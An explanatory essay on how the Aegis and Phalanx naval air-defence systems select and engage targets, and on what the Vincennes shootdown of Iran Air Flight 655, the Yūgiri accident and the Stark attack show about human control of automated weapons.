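# Aegis, Phalanx and the USS Vincennes Shootdown in Debates over Weapon Autonomy

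## How Aegis can fire, with and without a person's order

Aegis and Phalanx are weapon systems that defend warships against missiles and aircraft. Aegis joins a ship's main radar, its computers and its long-range missiles into one system. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, meant to stop missiles that get past the ship's other defences. Both have been in US Navy service since the 1980s, and both can fire without a person ordering each shot. People who argue about these systems often cite two accidents. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx.

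Writers on autonomous weapons draw different lessons from this history, and all three positions below depend on who or what orders the shot. The US advocacy group ARI, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), lists Aegis and Phalanx as evidence that weapons with autonomous functions are decades old. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, warns that this long record has made a reduced human role in targeting look acceptable. The defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects the comparison between Aegis and future robotic weapons. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he answers "No, we don't" to people who say that militaries already have such weapons in Aegis. He argues that sailors supervise Aegis and can switch it off, while a robot hunting for targets far away would have nobody beside it.

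### Terms

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which the naval officer Christi Montgomery (2019) quotes in *Trust in the Machine*, and it includes weapons that a person can override. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) points out that no definition has international agreement, and counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision.

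*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) sorts weapons by what happens if nobody acts. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, one with a human on the loop continues unless a person halts it, and one with a human out of the loop gives nobody a chance to intervene before the damage is done. The paper also treats autonomous weapons as mostly a future technology, so Aegis with automatic firing enabled counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition but not in Scharre's usage. Some of the disagreement over precedent is only about this difference in definition.

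The crew of a warship reads the sensors and directs the weapons from the combat information centre. The watch there is ten or twelve people, according to Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, when Scharre (2018) visited it for *Army of None*. A tactical action officer directs the fight on the captain's behalf. Other sailors watch the radar, listen for the radar signals of approaching aircraft, call unknown aircraft by radio and operate the missiles.

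The crew follow tracks on their screens. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, and the crew and other ships refer to it by its track number. To find out whose aircraft a track represents, the ship can send an IFF (Identification Friend or Foe) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, a naval officer's master's thesis (Calfee, 2003), lists the kinds of code. Mode II gives a military aircraft's own number. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, which air traffic controllers rely on. Mode IV is encrypted, and only friendly forces can answer it properly.

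### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with the SPY-1 radar, which can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. Its flat antenna faces are fixed to the ship's superstructure and steer their beams electronically, without a rotating dish. The U.S. Navy's fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts the radar's capacity at more than 100 targets. The radar detects targets without any action from the crew at that moment, but operators have shaped the detection beforehand by giving it sectors to concentrate on. They also have to allow for its errors. Montgomery notes that a turbulent atmosphere or a cluttered coastline can produce false contacts and hide real ones.

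Once the radar detects an object, Aegis's central computer, Command and Decision, forms a track. It merges data from several sensors into a single file, as Watermolen (2025) explains in *The shield of the fleet*, a Navy account of the system. Other ships and aircraft in the group send their own tracks over data links. The crew monitors the tracks for any that need attention.

People do the most work at the identification stage. Somebody has to label the track as friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile, and Calfee lists the cues a crew uses: altitude, speed, course, point of origin, radar emissions, IFF reply, and any answer to a radio warning. The thesis gives each cue a score for a computer simulation of such a crew. Emissions from a hostile fire-control radar score 800 points, while very high speed and very low altitude score 100 each. The simulated officers call a track hostile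 at 600 points when the general threat level is lowest and at 450 when it is highest. The scores are part of a model of human judgement based partly on interviews with air-defence experts, and Aegis does not use them. Real crews resemble the simulated one in that they need less evidence to call an aircraft hostile when they expect an attack.

Watermolen writes that the operators then choose the weapon, while a second computer, the Weapon Control System, calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters. Newer versions of Aegis also help choose the weapon. In an interview for The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin described software that pairs weapons with targets, for example by comparing an early shot at long range with a later one closer in.

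In an ordinary engagement, one person gives the order to fire and another presses the button. In the last part of their flight, many of the ship's missiles depend on a separate shipboard radar called an illuminator, which points a beam at the target so that the missile can home in on the reflection. A Ticonderoga-class cruiser has four illuminators and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three, which limits how many missiles can be in their final approach at once. The computers schedule the use of the illuminators. Some newer missiles, such as the SM-6, carry their own radar seekers and depend less on the illuminators.

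### Doctrine statements and the levels of automation

Crews can automate much of this work in advance with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set what Command and Decision does with every track that meets stated conditions. A condition can concern the track's position, its course and speed, its identity label, its IFF reply, or whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Officers and senior sailors write these rules, so the system does not learn them from data.

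*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the options from least to most automatic. The table below follows that order and adds a detail on Auto SM from Calfee.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track and its data | Labels the track and runs any engagement |
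| IFF doctrine | Queries aircraft inside a set area | Reads the replies and labels the track |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply | Sets the criteria and can still label tracks by hand |
| Drop-track doctrine | Removes tracks that look like false contacts, such as weather | Sets the criteria |
| Auto SM (for Standard Missile) | Picks out threatening tracks and readies the missiles | Presses the fire button |
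| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the set limits | Can stop the engagement |

Kahn and colleagues took the Aegis half of their comparison from Calfee's thesis and a 1991 Navy training manual, and the thesis supports their account on the main points. It also separates weapons doctrine, which includes Auto SM and Auto-Special, from the IFF, identification and drop-track rules, which only help the crew sort tracks. Ranking all of these on a single scale obscures that difference. A ship can run all the sorting rules with no weapons doctrine active. It can also use different weapons doctrine for different threats at the same time, with Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond.

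Public descriptions of Aegis's firing modes do not fully agree. *Army of None* lists four: manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special. Semi-Auto, in which the computer works out part of the firing solution and the crew does the rest, is missing from both Calfee's list of doctrines and the CSET table. Kahn and colleagues describe Auto SM as an alert that prompts the crew to engage by hand. This understates the automation, since in Calfee's thesis the missiles are already set to launch when the crew presses a button.

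An older list that still circulates gives the modes as semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. Its order does not mean that the last two modes are more autonomous than Auto-Special. "Casualty" probably refers to a fallback for a damaged system, since sailors also use the word for broken equipment. The three descriptions based on doctrine agree on the point that matters most for the debate, which is that only Auto-Special allows a missile to leave the ship without somebody pressing a button to fire it.

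### An Auto-Special rule at work

The limits in this example are invented. Suppose a destroyer's officers expect sea-skimming missiles from the north-east and write this Auto-Special statement: if an air track is faster than 450 knots, lower than 1,000 feet, on a bearing between 000 and 090 degrees from the ship, and closer than 12 nautical miles, then engage it.

| Condition | Incoming missile | Climbing airliner |
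|---|---|---|
| Speed above 450 knots | 600 knots: met | 320 knots: not met |
| Altitude below 1,000 feet | 50 feet: met | 9,000 feet: not met |
| Bearing 000 to 090 degrees | 040 degrees: met | 050 degrees: met |
| Range under 12 nautical miles | 10 miles: met | 11 miles: met |
| Result | Aegis fires unless a person stops it | No automatic engagement |

The missile covers ten miles a minute, so the crew has about sixty seconds before it hits. The airliner is in the same part of the sky and almost as close, but it meets only two of the four conditions the rule requires.

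The rule uses only speed, height and position, so it works only as far as those measurements separate missiles from airliners. A friendly fighter flying low and fast would meet every condition, so the officers would want to exclude tracks with a valid friendly IFF reply. A missile diving from high altitude would be above the altitude limit, so the rule would not cover it. If the officers removed that limit to include the missile, an airliner cruising at 480 knots through the same sector would also qualify. They could then exclude any track labeled neutral, but the airliner's safety would depend on the label being correct.

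### Switching the rule on and blocking a launch

Work on a ship's doctrine starts months before a deployment. By Galluch's account in *Army of None*, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists drafts the statements to suit the region and its threats, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the weapons doctrine with the launchers disabled to see whether local traffic would set it off. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority to the tactical action officer in written orders. Activation takes seconds, and one button can activate a package of statements if the ship faces more missiles than its crew can handle one by one. Galluch preferred to leave weapons doctrine off unless a fight was likely, and had spent months at a time in the Gulf without any active.

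Aegis also has a key-operated hardware switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out, or is in but the light is red, no voltage reaches the launchers and nothing can fire, whatever the doctrine statements contain. Turning the key changes the light to green and allows the weapons to fire.

At Dahlgren, Galluch's team ran simulated shots in each setting. The manual shot took well under a minute from start to launch, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. For Auto-Special, the sailors activated the doctrine but kept the key at red. When a simulated threat appeared, Galluch ordered the key turned to green, and the missiles launched within a few seconds. The tactical action officer then immediately turned the key back to red. In a final run, the crew let the system fire, then pushed a button to destroy its missile in flight.

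In that demonstration, the key was turned after the threat had appeared, so a person in effect approved that particular shot, even though the setting nominally put a human on the loop. Had the key already been green, the captain's approval would have covered any track that met the rule, including tracks nobody had yet seen. Montgomery likewise thinks the switch and the Navy's habits around it turn a system capable of supervised autonomy into one with a human in the loop. The Dahlgren runs were simulations under an experienced captain with a visitor watching, so they are better evidence of what the Navy teaches than of what a crew does under attack.

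Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea to show the risk of caution. The key is off when supersonic missiles arrive, and the ship is lost while its crew is still reacting. Galluch accepted part of this argument, saying that manual control works against one or two missiles, but that a dozen people who are also directing fighters and fighting off small boats can miss things. Calabrese went further in the interview with The War Zone, saying that Aegis could in theory have operated fully autonomously from the beginning, and that how much it does alone is a choice that depends on how far crews trust it. Calabrese expected operators to move towards "command by negation", stepping in only to forbid a shot. That is the view of the company that builds the system. The combat systems operators Montgomery interviewed were warier, partly because they did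 not fully understand how their own doctrine statements would interact.

### What Aegis cannot identify

All of these settings depend on knowing what a tracked object is, and Aegis is more limited at this than its reputation suggests. In his August 1988 endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to make that judgement.

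The radar measures an object's position and movement, but it doesn't produce a picture that would let a sailor tell a fighter from an airliner. Identification doctrine can label a track "neutral" if it flies like a commercial flight, because airliners keep to predictable heights, speeds and courses, but this is an inference from behaviour. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate this when they write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. The system could give the crew an altitude and an IFF code that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to judge whether the aircraft was one.

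IFF is not a fully reliable way to identify an aircraft. A pilot can change some of the codes, so Calfee's simulated crew gives more weight to an aircraft's radar emissions, which are much harder to fake. A missing reply is even more ambiguous because it can come from an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a fault in the ship's own equipment. The 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned officers about such faults and advised them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, the instruction was "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

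## How Phalanx fires, and why the Yūgiri hit the aircraft towing its target

Phalanx does in a single mount what Aegis does with equipment spread across a ship. The mount carries a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled gun, and needs little from the ship beyond electric power and cooling water. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which makes the gun, advertises Phalanx as "completely autonomous" from the search for a target to the check that it is destroyed (*PHALANX Close In Weapon System*, 2024). This is accurate for one of the weapon's settings, but in another an operator has to fire the gun.

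### The firing cycle

The search radar measures the range, bearing, speed, heading and height of objects around the ship. By the usual public account, the computer then treats an object as a threat if it is getting closer, is heading for the ship or could still turn to hit it, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so a friendly aircraft that meets these conditions also counts as a target.

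When an object passes the test, the mount swings to face it and the tracking radar takes over at roughly 8 kilometres. This radar covers much less of the sky but measures position more precisely. The computer waits until the chance of a hit is high, typically at about 2 kilometres, and then either opens fire or recommends that the operator fire.

Phalanx corrects its aim as it fires. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how far the rounds are missing the target and adjusts the gun to reduce the miss. A gun that aimed only by prediction would repeat the same error with every round.

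Phalanx can also stop firing by itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists kill assessment and cease fire among the system's automatic functions. But a wrecked target can still meet the conditions of the threat test. In October 1989, the USS El Paso's Phalanx hit a drone in a live-fire exercise off the US East Coast and, by most accounts, fired on it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

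In the automatic setting, the gun fires at whatever passes the test unless a person stops it. In the manual setting, the radars still search and track, but an operator must give the command to fire. A separate hold-fire control prevents or stops firing while tracking continues, so an operator can veto a shot without losing the target. A human is therefore in the loop in the manual setting and on the loop in the automatic one. The current version, Block 1B, has an infrared camera for use against small boats and helicopters. A later U.S. Navy fact file describes this use as "man-in-the-loop", while the engagement of missiles and aircraft remains automatic.

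### Seven seconds and 333 rounds

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres in 6.7 seconds. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun fires about 333 rounds in that time. Later mounts fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 500 in the same time.

Many of those rounds come too late to help. They leave the barrel at about 1,100 metres a second. If air resistance is ignored, a round fired when the missile is 2 kilometres away meets it 1.4 seconds later, about 1.6 kilometres from the ship. If the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 500 metres out, the last useful round has to leave the gun when the missile is about 640 metres away. That allows 4.5 seconds of useful fire, or about 227 rounds at the slower rate. The distance matters because wreckage keeps moving and can hit the ship. In 1983 the frigate USS Antrim shot down a drone, and debris bounced off the sea into the ship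 and killed a civilian instructor.

In manual mode, an operator has to notice the recommendation to fire, judge it and act on it within a few seconds. For each second the operator spends deciding, the missile comes 300 metres closer and the gun could have fired 50 rounds. In automatic mode, the gun can fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

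The destroyer USS Gravely had about this much time on 30 January 2024, when the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites officials who said that US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, but that this one came within a mile before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. It was the first time a US ship had needed the gun since the interceptions began in late 2023. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) says such missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile would have covered the last mile to the Gravely in five or six seconds.

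Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed that the Gravely had used Phalanx, but would not explain why the ship had not destroyed the missile farther out. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced the interception without naming the weapon. The episode is good evidence that Phalanx works in combat, but it is evidence of autonomous fire only if the gun was in automatic mode, which CENTCOM's announcement does not establish.

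### The accident of 4 June 1996

The Yūgiri was taking part in Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a multinational exercise, about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. An A-6E Intruder from the carrier USS Independence was towing a target for the ship's two Phalanx guns. Lieutenant Commander William Royster was flying, with Lieutenant Keith Douglas as bombardier-navigator.

The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the fullest account of what followed. The jet approached from the ship's left at 700 feet and 340 knots, in clear weather. The exercise tested how quickly the crew could respond to an air threat. They had to identify the jet, then find the towed target and fire on it with live ammunition. The target was only about six feet long, but its radar-reflecting material made it easier to lock on to.

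The gun instead hit the aircraft in the centre of the fuselage. The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed and the jet began to spin. Both men ejected, and a boat from the Yūgiri picked them up within minutes. Royster needed surgery for cuts to the face, while Douglas had only abrasions and soon returned to duty. American and Japanese officials suspended live firing by the ships until they had an explanation.

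Accounts differ on how far the target was behind the aircraft. US officials said about 2.5 miles, but Toshinori Yanagiya, the Japanese defence official in charge of training, told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long. A user-written entry, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), has a third figure. At 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, the target would have been more than 20 seconds behind the aircraft by the US figure and less than a second behind by Yanagiya's.

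| Origin of the figure | Tow length | Time between aircraft and target passing the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Yanagiya | 100 metres | 0.6 seconds |
| US officials | about 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) | 23 seconds |
| Aviation Safety Network | 5.5 to 6 kilometres | 31 to 34 seconds |

If the target was 23 seconds behind the aircraft, the crew could have let the aircraft pass before firing, and an order given too early would explain the accident. A 100-metre cable would have put both in range at once, so the airmen would have been in danger whenever the order was given. The longer figures are more plausible, because nobody planning a live shoot would want a crewed aircraft 100 metres from the target. Japanese defence officials objected at the time to the idea that their forces could not tell a warplane from a target towed far behind it.

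### From mechanical failure to human error

Japanese officials first suspected that the gun had malfunctioned. Yanagiya said mechanical failure might have been a cause, and other defence officials told reporters that the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the aircraft. Tensuke Kobayashi, a Japanese navy official, also suspected mechanical trouble, and said in The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane* that the gun had apparently fired when it was not meant to.

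The head of the Japanese navy later rejected that explanation and blamed human error by the crew, as Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported. Japan's Defense Agency released the result of its investigation on 23 October 1996. According to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), the investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the American aircraft to confirm its position. They also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. Both officers faced disciplinary action.

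This finding establishes who gave the order to fire, but not why the gun was tracking the aircraft. Commander Katsuhiro Otsuki, who presented the finding, is not reported to have addressed that point. The two explanations in circulation are that the radar locked on to the aircraft from the start, or that it locked on to the target and its aim then moved up the tow cable. Both are conjecture unless the Defense Agency's full findings settle the matter.

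An early lock on the aircraft is plausible given how the threat test works. The A-6 and its target were flying at the same speed and on nearly the same course, so no speed or heading limit could have excluded the aircraft without also excluding the target. The A-6 was also much larger and arrived first. Its crew's safety depended on people checking what the gun was tracking or delaying the order to fire until the aircraft was clear.

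The gun's setting affects how much of the accident to attribute to automation. If the gun was in manual, the officer's order led to a shot at a particular track, which somebody could have checked. If it was in automatic, the order may only have released the hold-fire control, and the computer would then have fired at the next object to pass its test. The reported finding does not include the setting. Either way, a person ordered fire too soon, so the Yūgiri accident is a poor example of a weapon opening fire without a human order.

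### The Jarrett's gun and the Missouri

A closer example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi troops in Kuwait when Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* describes how flares and chaff (a cloud of radar-reflecting material) confused the missile's guidance. The missile passed close behind the Missouri, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

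The frigate USS Jarrett was a few miles away with its Phalanx reportedly in automatic mode. According to the usual account, the gun locked on to the Missouri's chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship without injuring anyone. If so, the Jarrett's crew had earlier decided to leave the gun in automatic with a friendly ship nearby, but nobody aboard chose the target it fired at.

This account deserves less weight than the inquiry findings on the Yūgiri because the detail about the gun's setting comes from later retellings. It is also incomplete, since a chaff cloud drifts with the wind and should be too slow to pass a minimum-speed test. The operators may have set the minimum very low, or the radar may have picked up something else in the same direction.

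### The Stark's gun, which never fired

On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake. The Stark's Phalanx did not fire.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with many passages blacked out. Sharp found that the Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had even switched it to manual. Its operator had left the combat information centre for the toilet at about 8:50 pm, some twenty minutes before the missiles hit. At 9:03 another sailor asked to send the approaching jet a radio warning, and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, told him to wait. The jet turned towards the ship at 9:05, but nobody in the centre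 noticed for about two minutes, and by then the first missile was in flight.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account a few days after the attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. They normally kept it in manual, he said, because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1987) agreed, arguing that Brindel would have been derelict to use automatic in such crowded skies. Industry sources disputed this in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, pointing out that a crew can program Phalanx to look only for objects as fast as a missile. That limit would protect helicopters and other slow aircraft, but it would do less for fighter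 jets, which can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 miles an hour.

Sharp's finding is better evidence than Brindel's remarks to reporters, because the investigators formally questioned the crew and examined the state of the equipment. But the captain's worry about friendly aircraft was legitimate. A gun in automatic might kill people its crew never meant to harm, but in stand-by it gives no protection against a missile that nobody has noticed.

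Setting Phalanx to automatic might not have saved the Stark either. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* judged that Phalanx could have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned its side to the attack. The ship never turned, and the missiles arrived near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. Sharp also found that the gun had intermittently failed a routine test because of a badly connected wire, and that the crew had not fired it since 22 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief and that both left the service.

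## How the Vincennes came to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the Stark failed to defend itself against an attack, another American warship in the Gulf, the Vincennes, mistakenly fired two missiles at Flight 655. The plane was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown for the U.S. Department of Defense, listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

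Fogarty had unusually good evidence. Aegis had recorded every track and most of the buttons the crew pressed, and Navy engineers at Dahlgren recovered almost all of the data. Fogarty's team then compared the recordings with what the crew remembered. The main gap is that the engineers could not recover what Rogers and the two senior officers beside him did at their own consoles.

### A gunfight under the airway

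That morning the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw thirteen armed boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard near merchant ships by the Strait of Hormuz. The Vincennes's helicopter went to watch them, and at 06:15 GMT its crew reported that one group had fired at the helicopter. Rogers took both ships towards the boats at high speed. When two of the boats turned towards him, he asked for permission to attack and got it. The ships opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner took off, and the Vincennes kept firing until 07:03.

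The chase took the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters. Censors removed that finding from the version of Fogarty's report published in 1988, and Admiral Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) writes that Anthony Less, the admiral who approved the attack, did not know that the ship was in Iranian waters. Cox also thinks the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning.

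The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had also flown from there during a naval battle in April. None of the Vincennes's crew had been in combat on the ship before that day.

### Seven minutes and eight seconds

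Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late. It climbed normally towards 14,000 feet and stayed inside a 20-mile-wide civil airway, a little over three miles from the centreline. The table gives times in GMT and distances from the Vincennes in nautical miles. The figures in the middle column come from the Aegis recordings or from radio warnings that matched them.

| Time | Flight 655 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
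| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The Vincennes tells Less that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
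| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The frigate USS Sides sends a last radio warning |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,400 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

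Rogers learned of a possible air threat only about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was directing the fight against the boats. The forward gun had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Less agreed to the plan to shoot but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire because nobody had picked up radar emissions from it.

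At about 06:51, one officer saw the track slowly rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the suggestion.

The radio warnings were a poor test of the aircraft's intentions. The ship sent them on the military and international distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the international frequency. The wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for the civil band, and retuning it to an air traffic frequency could take an hour.

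The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft with less advanced equipment. Two of them concluded it was an airliner and remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The Sides's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it gave off no radar signals and because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Cox goes further, saying Carlson took it for an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own.

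### The recordings and the crew's reports

The crew's account differed from the recordings on each of the measurements that could have helped to identify the aircraft.

| | Aegis recorded | Crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | about 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet, by one operator's account |
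| Altitude around launch | about 12,950 feet, climbing | 6,000 to 10,000 feet, and in some accounts falling |
| Speed near the end | 380 to 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |

The Mode II code mattered because the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100. Flight 655 never sent that code, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with equipment that could send it. Fogarty traced the mistake to a separate IFF display used by the identification supervisor, the sailor responsible for identifying each track.

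That display accepted replies only from a chosen area, known as a range gate. When the supervisor selected Flight 655, the gate lay over Bandar Abbas, where the aircraft was taking off. The supervisor left the track selected for almost ninety seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the gate stayed near the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. By then the airliner was several miles from the gate, and an IFF reply from any military aircraft at Bandar Abbas could appear to come from Flight 655.

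A signal from a transponder on the ground nearly 50 miles away would not normally reach a ship, but that day a layer of air over the warm sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting. Fogarty could not determine which aircraft had replied but named an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as possibilities. Cox considers an F-14 on the ground most likely. The main Aegis computer, which links every IFF reply to a track, had recorded only the civil code for Flight 655. When another operator queried Flight 655 again after the F-14 report, it replied only in Mode III.

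The supervisor also looked for the flight in the airline timetable. Cox writes that the search failed because the room was dark, the aircraft was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was roughly 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the senior officers informed over an internal voice circuit, then began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either swapped the range and altitude figures or read out only the range, which was falling and which listeners mistook for altitude.

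The crew may have picked up some of the wrong figures after the missile was fired. One sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. Fogarty matched this to the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. This cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before firing, but it is a reason to trust the recordings over the crew's memory of exact numbers.

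Fogarty also suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, based on analysis by two Navy medical officers, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. On this account, once the coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit an attack. According to General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation as head of US Central Command, the coordinator used every gap on the circuit to remind the officers about the aircraft and was shouting by the end. Crist found no logical explanation for the reports. The psychological account fits this behaviour, but it is an interpretation made weeks later, and Fogarty wrote only that such factors "may have played a major role".

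### The people who fired the missiles

People made every decision that led to the launch. An operator labelled the flight "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order that applied to every aircraft coming out of Iran. Aegis had an active rule for labelling tracks as enemies, but it covered only objects flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which no airliner could match.

The crew had trouble firing the missile. The missile system supervisor pressed a button more than twenty times to request an illuminator for it. Aegis rejected each request because the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer who had to authorise it, had not finished an earlier step. The system prompted the coordinator five times to select a weapon, and each time the coordinator pressed "engage" or "assign" instead. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Three seconds later, the coordinator found the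 right button, marked "standard missile". The supervisor then got an illuminator, asked for the order to be confirmed aloud, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The missile launched three seconds later.

This record is the best evidence that the Vincennes did not fire under Auto-Special, because an automatic engagement would have required none of these button presses. The written finding on doctrine is less helpful because censors blacked out its first item, which may have covered the ship's weapons doctrine. The readable items include alerts meant to draw the crew's attention to approaching aircraft, but Fogarty found that no track triggered any of them. The airliner passed through the distances that both air alerts covered, so either some further condition excluded it or the alerts were not working as written.

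The ship's two Phalanx guns took no part in the shootdown. One was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with hold fire on. The airliner, eight miles away, was also far outside the guns' range.

### "It functioned as designed"

Fogarty judged Aegis's performance "excellent" and wrote that it had functioned as designed. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had had only the system's data. Crowe doubted this. He thought the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 report, because it had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship during a battle, and did not answer warnings, and because Rogers had very little time. Crowe also thought it unlikely that the reports of descent had decided whether Rogers fired. Crist, reading the same evidence, thought that the last of them "may have been pivotal".

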